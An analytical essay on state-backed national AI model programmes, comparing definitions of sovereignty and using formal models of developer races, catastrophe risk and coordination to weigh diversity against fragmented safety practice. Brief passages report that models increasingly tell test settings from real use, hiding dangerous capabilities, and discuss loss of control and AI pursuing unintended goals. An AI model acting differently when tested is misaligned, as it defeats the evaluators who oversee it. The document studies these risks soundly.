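# National AI model programmes: do they diversify AI development or fragment safety practice?

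## What national model programmes are, and the two claims about them

A national model programme is a state-funded or state-favoured effort to build general-purpose AI models domestically. The builder may be a public body or a company chosen by the government. The resulting national models range from those trained from scratch to adapted versions of American or Chinese models. Governments usually call the policy "sovereign AI". *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) derives the term from digital sovereignty, the older idea that a state should control the digital technology its society runs on. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off most of the activity. Two years later, Chavez listed government-backed model projects in Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

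*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution in Washington and a Brussels institute, reduces governments' case for AI sovereignty to four aims: keeping critical systems secure and running, capturing economic value, matching AI to local language, law and norms, and gaining influence over international rules. Countries rank these aims differently. The London institute Chatham House puts security first for Israel, growth for Japan and Vietnam, and public services for Indonesia and Thailand. It also argues that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. It expects middle powers (states or blocs that host no frontier developer but have weight as markets or rule-makers) to settle for chosen niches. South Korea has fit that description less well since October 2026,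 when its government announced its own frontier project.

Supporters say that national programmes make the world less dependent on a few American and Chinese developers and serve languages and cultures that those developers neglect. Critics say that the programmes divide scarce compute, talent and safety expertise among too many projects and weaken common standards.

### How a large model is made

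A developer begins with pre-training. It collects a very large body of text, splits the text into tokens (a token is roughly a word) and trains a network to predict the next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The result is a base model. Base models vary widely in size. By Chavez's figures, Singapore's first SEA-LION models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 980 billion tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4 had roughly 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on roughly 13 trillion tokens.

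The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It includes instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, and safety training, which teaches it to refuse some of them. A prompt that gets around the refusals is called a jailbreak. If the added data is instead a large body of ordinary text, in Thai for example, developers call the process continued pre-training. At deployment, the developer either keeps the parameters on its own servers and offers access to the model, or publishes them. A model with published parameters is called open-weight. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies.

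Compute is the processing capacity that all this takes, mostly on specialised chips called GPUs. It is usually measured in GPU hours; 500,000 GPU hours would keep 1,000 chips busy for about three weeks. Building on someone else's base model saves most of the expense of pre-training, and *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that many teams with limited resources do this. These teams also inherit properties of the base model, such as its balance of languages, its factual errors and any weaknesses in its safety training.

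### The programmes in late 2026

British universities are training public models from scratch through UK-LLM, a project led from University College London with Bangor University's Welsh-language unit among its partners. It is building models that speak Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* puts the project's research on how far models generalise rather than memorise at more than half a million GPU hours. Switzerland's Apertus is also public, and is fully open so that outsiders can audit it. Chatham House describes it as a way to avoid reliance on foreign commercial providers. Japan went further towards self-sufficiency with Fugaku-LLM, which its builders trained from scratch on a supercomputer with Fujitsu processors. It is the only model in Chavez's 2024 table built without Nvidia's chips. Chatham House says Japan's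 more recent agreements make Nvidia a partner in "homegrown" development.

Ukraine based its national model on Google's open-weight Gemma because, according to a Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report on open-source AI, "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Singapore's team trained the first SEA-LION from scratch, then switched to adapting existing models, building the second version on Meta's Llama 3 and the third on Gemma 2.

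France favours a private company, Mistral. The French government supported its 2023 financing round, and French officials used the Paris AI summit of February 2025 to show off the company and attract capital to it, according to *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025). By mid-2026, businesses still used Mistral less widely than its American rivals, according to *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency*, a commentary by the consultancy Thoughtworks.

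A single London start-up, Cosine, is building Britain's Lumen Sovereign model. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the government gave the company 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer at Bristol, and secured an option to join its next funding round. BT, Lloyds, BAE Systems and other large firms then signed memoranda to help define the model's uses, security requirements and governance standards. It is unclear how far Cosine is starting from scratch. Tech.eu reports that the company will use its own datasets at every stage of training and will not adapt an existing open-source model. Cosine describes taking a "known-good" architecture, enlarging it and applying continual pre-training. Continual pre-training starts from a model that has already been pre-trained, so the two accounts agree only if that earlier model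 is Cosine's own. The company aims to deploy Lumen by the end of 2026, but in late October techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* still described it as under development.

India funds several model developers at once through its IndiaAI Mission. One product is BharatGen, a family of models for Indian languages. A white paper from the government's Principal Scientific Adviser sets out shared compute, common repositories of Indian data and many separate efforts across text, speech and particular sectors. The Tribune's *India eyes foundation model of AI that supports national requirements, reduces external* summarised the paper in March 2026.

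South Korea runs a knockout competition, and its changes in 2026 show how unsettled these programmes are. The science ministry began in mid-2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading frontier models. In January 2026 it dropped two teams (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026), and it later added Motif Technologies. In August it cut Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, even though Motif had done well on global benchmarks (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, 2026). The ministry gave 40 of 100 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert judgement and 25 to users. Safety had no separate share of the points, although the experts credited LG for its management of AI risks.

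By September the government was doubting its own design. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as saying that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", although he promised to finish it. A week later the government added a second track. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the state will take equity in a separate frontier project, participating companies must match the money, and the older competition will turn towards industrial uses. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the competition will have two finalists in February 2027 and that the frontier project will start in March. The ministry will offer the finalists first refusal on places in the frontier project,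 according to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026). The competition's newest model is LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, which the company made available to developers free of charge on 9 November 2026.

Gulf states are funding efforts to become more independent in AI, but they rely heavily on foreign partners. Falcon's Emirati developers trained it from scratch, but they used Amazon's cloud and, Chavez notes, primarily English-language sources. The Emirates have since agreed to host OpenAI's first Stargate data centre outside the United States. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns HUMAIN, which invests heavily in Arabic models, while China's Huawei supports the Saudi government's cloud services.

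### Three definitions and some hard cases

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, a team at Seoul National University, looked for an accepted definition of a "sovereign" language model in academic papers, policy reports, industry memos and interviews, and found none. They wrote their own in three parts:

1. Domestic companies or institutions are the main developers, typically with close ties to a national AI agenda or public funding.
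2. The training data come from local sources, or the developers have curated them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. Its makers or backers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centred ones.

Tanner and colleagues define sovereignty for countries, not individual models, as "a spectrum of strategies" that increase a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI but stop well short of self-sufficiency. They argue that almost no country could control the whole supply chain, from minerals and chips to models and talent, and recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies and spreads them over several suppliers and allies. This advice suits the American technology companies that donate to both institutes, though the institutes state that no donation influenced the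 findings.

Frazier, a legal scholar, uses "AI sovereignty" to mean domestic control over data, compute, talent and energy. It is strong when all of these come from domestic sources and weak when trusted allies hold some of the control.

| Case | Chae and colleagues | Tanner and colleagues | Frazier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Sovereign | Adds to France's room for choice; other dependencies remain | A bid for strong sovereignty; weak while France needs American chips |
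| Qwen (Alibaba, China) | Sovereign | One asset of a country that leads across most of the chain | Nearest to strong, depending on the origin of the chips |
| Typhoon (Thailand, built on Llama 3) | A clear case of a sovereign model | A modest step that leaves the base model foreign | Weak at best |

Chae and colleagues and Frazier disagree most about Typhoon, a Thai model derived from Llama. Chae and colleagues look at purpose and data, so a Llama derivative trained on carefully chosen Thai text easily meets their criteria. Frazier's four inputs do not include a base model, but he treats reliance on Chinese open-source models as giving up some independence. By the same reasoning, Typhoon's reliance on an American model leaves it with weak sovereignty at best, and only if Thailand can regard the United States as a trusted ally.

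The Seoul team's reasoning about Mistral is thin. They cite the company's talk of European data sovereignty, its benchmarks in French, German and Spanish, and its name, which is also the name of a wind in southern France. None of this shows where the training data came from, as their second criterion requires. Falcon, which they mention as a sovereign initiative, also has trouble meeting that criterion because its sources are mostly English.

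Qwen is also an awkward case because a ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi that adopts it comes to depend on a Chinese developer, even though Qwen may well be a Chinese alternative to American models. In a dispute about dependence on American and Chinese developers, Qwen therefore counts as one of the suppliers.

South Korea's ministry applies a stricter rule than any of these authors. Chae and colleagues cite Naver's HyperClovaX as one of the clearer cases of a sovereign model, but Digital Today reports that the ministry removed Naver Cloud from the competition in January 2026 because its entry was not original enough. A news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *South Korea Advances LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in Sovereign AI Race*, attributes the decision to the entry's use of foreign model components and pre-trained weights. Such a rule would also exclude Ukraine's model and Typhoon.

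The evidence therefore depends on whether adapted models count as national models. Including them makes national models numerous and cheap, with many sharing a base model, while excluding them leaves a much smaller and more expensive group. Safety can also be part of the definition. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* draws on a scheme by Singh and Sengupta with four pillars, which are data, compute, models and norms, and norms include both safety protocols and regulation. For a government that adopts this definition, some departure from other countries' safety rules is part of the purpose.

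### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for diversity runs as follows.

- **D1.** Dependence on a few foreign developers is dangerous.
- **D2.** National models fail independently of foreign ones.
- **D3.** National models can stand in for foreign ones when those fail or become unavailable.
- **D4.** National models serve local users better.

From these, supporters conclude that national programmes make the supply of AI both more robust and more useful.

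D1 is the most widely held premise. Chavez found the fear of being cut off in documents from Japan's Fugaku project and in a report by Australia's national science agency, which worried that foreign models might become too expensive, inaccessible or "abruptly changed". South Korea's vice-minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, cited export controls as a reason to build a domestic model when he announced the August results, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. Two months earlier, an American order had led Anthropic to shut off two of its models worldwide, which is the most direct evidence on D1.

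D2 conflates two kinds of independence. A model may be independent in supply, because nobody abroad can switch it off, or independent in its errors, because it does not share the faults of foreign models. Ukraine's Gemma derivative runs on Ukrainian hardware, so it is independent in supply. It is probably much less independent in its errors, since a weakness in Gemma may survive in any model built on it. That would be a correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a cause. Shared data can have the same effect. When a user asked a model from Taiwan's national academy for the date of National Day in 2023, it gave China's, 1 October. The developers blamed unexpected uses and hallucination, and Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the problem worse. Researchers can use formal models to work out how much a second developer helps when errors overlap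 to a given degree, and can measure how much the errors of different developers' models actually overlap.

Whether D3 holds depends on the task and on what else the country imports. The relevant evidence includes figures for compute, money and talent, and what users did after losing access in June 2026. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that companies now sell "sovereignty-as-a-service", which can disguise continued reliance on American technology. A government might have such a model and still be unable to replace the chips it runs on.

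D4 is separate from the other three. Tests in local languages can settle it, and it could justify a programme even if foreign suppliers never failed. But it does not support the case for resilience, and D1 to D3 would be just as strong if a national model were slightly worse than GPT-4o at Thai etiquette.

The case about fragmentation also has four premises.

- **F1.** Compute, talent and safety expertise are scarce, and each new programme takes some of them from better uses.
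- **F2.** New developers do less on safety than established ones.
- **F3.** National programmes weaken common standards.
- **F4.** National models are capable enough for this to matter.

Critics conclude that the programmes make safety practice worse worldwide. Safety practice here means what developers do to find and reduce dangers: testing, safeguards, security, incident reporting, and rules for when not to train or release a model.

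Few critics assert all four. Frazier's main worry is that states will favour military uses over public ones, and he adds that too much compartmentalisation would fragment research and delay breakthroughs. Tanner and colleagues warn of fragmented markets and standards and of duplicated or stranded investment. Chae and colleagues come closer to F2. They argue that developers pursuing cultural fit may underestimate safety, and they report no documented safety measures for the Thai and Nordic models they examined.

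F2 and F3 are different claims. F2 is the claim that a developer does less than common practice. F3 is the claim that safety practice is fragmented because developers follow different tests, thresholds or duties, so that nobody can compare the results or rely on them elsewhere. If South Korea tested its models rigorously by a method that no other country recognised, F3 would be true of it and F2 false. Audits of developers and attempts to jailbreak national models provide evidence about F2. Evidence about F3 comes from laws, voluntary commitments and the work of AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) provides some of this evidence by comparing the instruments that governments have adopted. Assessing F1 requires resource figures and comparisons with industries in which countries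 have either pooled their effort or duplicated it.

F4 connects the two arguments. A national model good enough to replace a frontier model in demanding work (D3) is probably good enough to be dangerous in careless hands, so a supporter who insists on D3 has conceded much of F4. A critic who dismisses national models as weak and a waste of compute makes F4 harder to defend, since a weak model with poor safeguards does limited harm. Usefulness and danger are less closely linked in less capable models. A model can keep a ministry's translation service running through a cut-off without being able to help anyone build a weapon, and a weak model can still give a patient bad medical advice.

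## Formal models: when another developer lowers risk and when it raises it

Supporters and critics of national programmes often have different failures in mind. Other things equal, more developers make loss of service less likely, because a hospital, for example, loses its AI service only if every model it could switch to fails at once. They also reduce the risk of dominance, in which a single company or state gets so far ahead that it can dictate terms to everyone else. But they make a catastrophe more likely, because one developer is enough to cause it, for example by releasing a model able to help with a biological weapon or by losing control of a system it has built.

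The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts risks by cause instead. It puts biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The two belong together when counting developers, because one developer is enough for either to occur.

### Loss of service

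Suppose that each developer's service has a probability p of failing in a crisis, and that a user can switch among n developers. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is pⁿ, which shrinks very quickly as n grows. In practice failures often share a cause, such as a flawed base model, a cloud provider or an export order. Reliability engineers meet the same problem with backup pumps and generators. Their simplest correction assigns a fraction β of each unit's failure probability to causes that hit every unit together and treats the rest as independent:

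P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that all n fail separately. The result is approximate because it double-counts the small chance that both happen. The table uses p = 0.1. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or β for AI developers.

| Developers | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
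| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

The risk of losing service never falls below βp, the shared part of the failure risk, however many developers there are. If half of the failure risk is shared, a second developer roughly halves the chance of losing service, and eight more barely reduce it further. A government that already has two suppliers would then gain more by reducing what they have in common than by paying for a third supplier with the same design.

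A national model has no single β, because different kinds of failure have different shared causes. For Ukraine's Gemma derivative, β is close to zero for an American cut-off, but it could be close to one for a hidden flaw in Gemma when the model is compared with other Gemma derivatives. Measurements of how similar models are give some indication of β for errors, but not for loss of supply.

The formula also assumes that a shared cause affects every developer, but a flaw in Gemma would affect Ukraine's model and the third SEA-LION and probably not Mistral's, so the formula understates the value of a supplier with different foundations. It overstates the value of additional models if n includes any that cannot take over the task or that a given user cannot reach. A Korean model does little for a clinic in Nairobi unless the clinic can run it and it handles Swahili, so a world with fifteen national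 models might still leave each country with only two or three usable ones.

### Catastrophe from a single developer

If developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the developers' failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

P(at least one) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all developers together. As an illustration, take three frontier developers at 1 percent each. The total is 3.0 percent. Now add ten national developers at 2 percent each, on the critics' assumption that newcomers do less on safety. The total rises to 20.7 percent. If the ten newcomers' models lack any dangerous capability, their pᵢ is zero and the total stays at 3.0 percent. If two of the ten reach dangerous capability and the others do not, it is 6.8 percent. In this calculation nearly everything depends on F4, the premise that national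 models are capable enough to matter.

Independence between developers reduces the risk of losing service, but it raises the risk of catastrophe. However the developers are linked, the chance of at least one catastrophe must lie between 2 percent, the largest single risk, and 23 percent, the sum of all the risks. If the risks are independent, the chance is 20.7 percent, close to the top of that range. It would be much lower if the danger came mainly from something all developers share, such as a training method that turns out to be unsafe for everybody, because the catastrophes would then tend to happen together. A supporter who argues that national models protect against loss of service because they fail independently therefore also accepts a risk of catastrophe near the top of the range, provided the models are dangerous at all.

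The product formula assigns a separate risk to each developer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that the industry as a whole produces a given amount of danger at a given level of research effort, and that each of N developers accounts for one Nth of that danger. Under this assumption, dividing the same activity among more developers adds no danger by itself. Which assumption fits a national programme depends on where its resources come from. If South Korea's planned frontier project bids chips and researchers away from American developers, Gan's assumption is closer. If the project brings in money that would otherwise have gone to roads or shipyards, it adds a new source of danger, and the product formula is closer.

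Tests don't measure pᵢ directly, either. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. This makes estimates for frontier developers less reliable and makes it harder to be sure that a newcomer's risk is zero.

A further assumption is that newcomers do not change how the other developers behave. Suppose the ten national models are harmless, but the competition leads the three frontier developers to hurry, raising their risk from 1 to 1.5 percent each. The total risk rises from 3.0 to 4.4 percent. Judging whether this is likely requires a model of how developers respond to each other.

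### Why competitors cut safety

The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

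The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill counts relative to corner-cutting, and the less a team gains by dropping precautions.

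Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ.
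2. The risk of disaster rises by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n.

The gain and the expected loss from cutting corners balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that ratio is 1 or more. An extra team lowers s because each team wins less often and so suffers less often from its own corner-cutting, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

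When each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To win, the runner-up would have to set its safety level Δ below s, for a payoff of s − Δ instead of the s(1 − e) it gets by losing. This isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, again up to 1.

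The table gives the probability of disaster that follows from these formulas when μ = 2. The value of μ is only an illustration.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk of disaster. More knowledge of the teams' capabilities usually does too, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own.

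Extra teams can lower the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. But at that level of enmity, extra teams help only once μ exceeds about 3.8, when the probability of disaster with two teams is already down to about 5 percent, so this exception offers little reassurance about races that are dangerous to begin with.

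The model counts only disasters caused by the winner, so a losing team that builds something dangerous a month later does no harm in it. The racing effect therefore adds to the risk from each extra developer in the product formula. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas developers in 2026 release one AI model after another and several can profit at the same time. It treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That paper proposes that developers promise in advance to share very large profits, which works much like reducing enmity because losers would get part of the prize.

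### Whether national developers would join the race

The public-information case offers a reply to the critics, because in it only the gap between the first two teams affects the leader's safety. A national developer far behind them does not affect it. Extra teams add danger in the model because they all draw their capabilities from the same range, so a close second becomes more likely as the number of teams grows. A university consortium building a Welsh-language model does not draw from the same range as OpenAI. The effect of national models on risk therefore depends heavily on how far they trail the leaders, and the figures on compute, money and talent are the best evidence of that.

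*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. Both tend to race when they are nearly level, but both pause when the gap is wide and they fear catastrophe enough, because the laggard would be risking catastrophe for a small chance of winning.

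They also find a less reassuring outcome, which they call "Subversion". The frontrunner expects to win and fears catastrophe, so it pauses. The laggard fears catastrophe less and races because it sees a chance to overtake. A trailing national programme that has no effect on the race now could therefore undo a later pause, if it has enough compute to catch up. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It models only two players, on the ground that computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does the same. It acknowledges that smaller states may be in the race and claims that its main result would still hold if they were included, but leaves the formal treatment for later.

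Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information has not held up well in models where developers can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continually adjust their speed, up to a maximum of 1, while a safety threshold, which can be thought of as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed, slower rate g. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

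Whether restraint can last depends on the "effective hazard", which measures how much the danger reduces the value of racing. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot hold each other to the safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A large enough shared danger can sustain restraint between selfish firms without any government involvement.

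Hidden progress makes this harder. A firm that can conceal its work for a period L builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to its rival's next move, and the prospect of that response deters the rival. This model fits AI development better because developers watch one another and change course. It supports the case for national programmes that publish their test results and weakens the case for secret military ones. But the model has only two firms, and with thirteen, each would have twelve rivals to watch.

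Gan's model varies the number of developers, each of which decides how much of its compute to spend on research that makes models more capable. A developer that speeds up gets the commercial benefit of reaching more capable models sooner but bears only its own share of the extra danger. That share shrinks as developers are added, so each becomes more willing to speed up. If each developer instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may do less capabilities research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

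In Gan's baseline, three competing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe before then. A shared rule on research effort would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. Several of the model's inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents the figures as an illustration, not as estimates, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

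In this formal model, publishing research lowers risk. If every developer published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Switzerland's Apertus comes closer to this than most AI models do. But Gan notes that in practice developers release work late and keep some research private. Gan also defines the danger as AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and leaves out the help that published models might give people who want to misuse them.

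A new developer could also be more careful than existing ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. This result formalises premise F1 and supports the critics. But the paper also lists "cautious public entry", alongside consolidation, among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments, and a well-run public laboratory might qualify.

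Even a careful newcomer adds some risk, so it lowers the total only if it also makes the other developers safer. In the earlier example of three developers at 1 percent each, adding a public laboratory at 0.5 percent raises the total from 3.0 to 3.5 percent if the others' risks stay the same. To break even, the laboratory would have to cut each of their risks by one sixth, to about 0.83 percent. It might do this by publishing safety research that the others use, or by taking customers from them and so reducing the reward for racing.

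Most of these models assume that developers calculate their interests and act on them. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people and language models played a simplified race of about nine rounds, in which unsafe development moved a company forward 1.5 steps a round instead of 1. People's choices varied more than those of the language models, which tended to extremes. Real developers may likewise include some that stay careful under pressure and some that are never careful. However, the risk in the game was a setback for the player who took it, so the way people played is weak evidence of how careful they would be when the risk falls on everyone else.

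### Misjudgement without rivalry

Many national programmes are public bodies that are not trying to beat anyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a danger that remains even when every actor cares only about the common good. In their model, each of N actors can take a step that affects all of them, such as publishing a model's parameters. Nobody knows the step's true value exactly. Each actor estimates it with its own random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

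Whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic actor, because one actor is enough to take it. If the step is in fact harmful and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With an illustrative 5 percent chance of misjudgement each, this is 14 percent for three actors and 40 percent for ten. Bostrom and colleagues use a case in which the harm is as large as the typical error in estimating it. Each actor then has about a 16 percent chance of misjudging the step, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent.

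Bostrom and colleagues' closest parallel to national AI is geoengineering. In their example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. If nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead, the temperature drops for everyone. An open-weight release has the same structure. Bostrom and colleagues add that obeying national law does not solve the problem where no international law applies, because the nation that views a step most favourably is the most likely to permit it. This supports common standards even among governments that trust each other completely.

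The proposed remedies all make each actor depend less on its own estimate. Actors can pool their evidence before deciding, or hold a majority vote and respect it. If neither is practical, each can demand a larger margin before acting. When both the true values and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for a single actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four, measured in standard deviations of the error. Under any of these remedies, a national laboratory would have to hold back some releases that it believes to be good.

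Like the catastrophe formula, the 40 percent figure assumes independence. Laboratories that share test results will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 5 percent however many laboratories there were. The curse also applies only to actors that can take the harmful step. A laboratory whose model adds nothing to what people can already download can do little damage by misjudging whether to release it.

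The strongest objection is that many past advances came from people who acted against the opinion of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with access to them presumably disapproved. They concede that their principle may not have improved matters had everyone followed it in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, bases its argument on that concession. The objection is strong for steps that others can reverse, such as starting a national programme or trying an unusual training method, because a mistake there wastes money but can be corrected. It is much weaker for publishing a model that might help someone make a weapon.

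### Reaching agreement with more parties

Agreement is the obvious remedy for racing and misjudgement, but it becomes harder with more developers. Among n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three parties form 3 pairs and thirteen form 78. If each pair had to settle which test results count as dangerous, accept each other's tests and check each other's compliance, going from three parties to thirteen would multiply the work by 26. With a shared standard, each party adopts one document and a common inspector visits each party, so a fourteenth party adds one adoption and one inspection site rather than thirteen more bilateral agreements.

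The number of pairs somewhat overstates the burden. Thailand and Switzerland, for example, have little need for an agreement about frontier models, since neither builds them. If every party must ratify a shared standard, the unilateralist's curse applies in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that any one party can then block a good agreement, as permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto. If each of thirteen parties had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good standard, the standard would fail 49 percent of the time. A standard that takes effect among those willing to join avoids this problem but leaves some developers outside.

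*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency inspect national systems of regulation, and that only states that pass be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This would give states a reason to join. Belfield thinks the scheme is feasible because frontier training needs so much compute that regulators can concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies. If that stays true, most national programmes will remain below the frontier, and only those that reach it would make agreement harder. Belfield acknowledges that cheaper or more widely distributed training would weaken the case for the scheme.

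The effect of a common standard also depends on what it covers. In Gan's baseline, requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, because the race would continue. The 4.1 percent figure comes from a common limit on research effort. A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common limit would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. By that reasoning, the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six American companies accepted safety controls and audits, may reduce danger through better safety work but leaves the incentive to hurry in place. Inspection can still help where it affects profits. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that lose the benefit of a product if someone discovers that they developed it unsafely, so a higher chance of discovery makes cutting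 corners less attractive.

### Concentration of power

The easiest way to end a race is to have fewer racers, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Supporters of national programmes object that a single developer of the best AI, or the government that controls it, could set any price, refuse service to countries it dislikes, build its own values into a system that everyone uses, or turn its lead into military superiority. Roussel and colleagues model this power as the "winner's advantage", which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. A larger advantage gives states more reason to race and more to fear from losing.

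Other developers limit that power by giving customers and governments an alternative, but the number of developers is a poor measure of how much they limit it. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and three equal developers score 0.33. Adding ten national developers with 1 percent of the market each, which leaves the first three with 30 percent each, lowers the score only to 0.27. A small national model could still strengthen a government's bargaining position, since a ministry with a working alternative can refuse a bad contract even if it never uses the alternative. This holds only if the model can do the ministry's work, so the argument from concentration of power depends on D3 as much as the argument from resilience does.

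A national programme can also concentrate power at home. If a government funds one company, takes shares in it and buys most of its output, the state may control the only domestic model available to citizens. Power would then be less evenly spread within countries, even though it was more evenly spread between them. A programme that supports several developers, as India's does, or that publishes everything, as Switzerland's does, avoids much of this problem.

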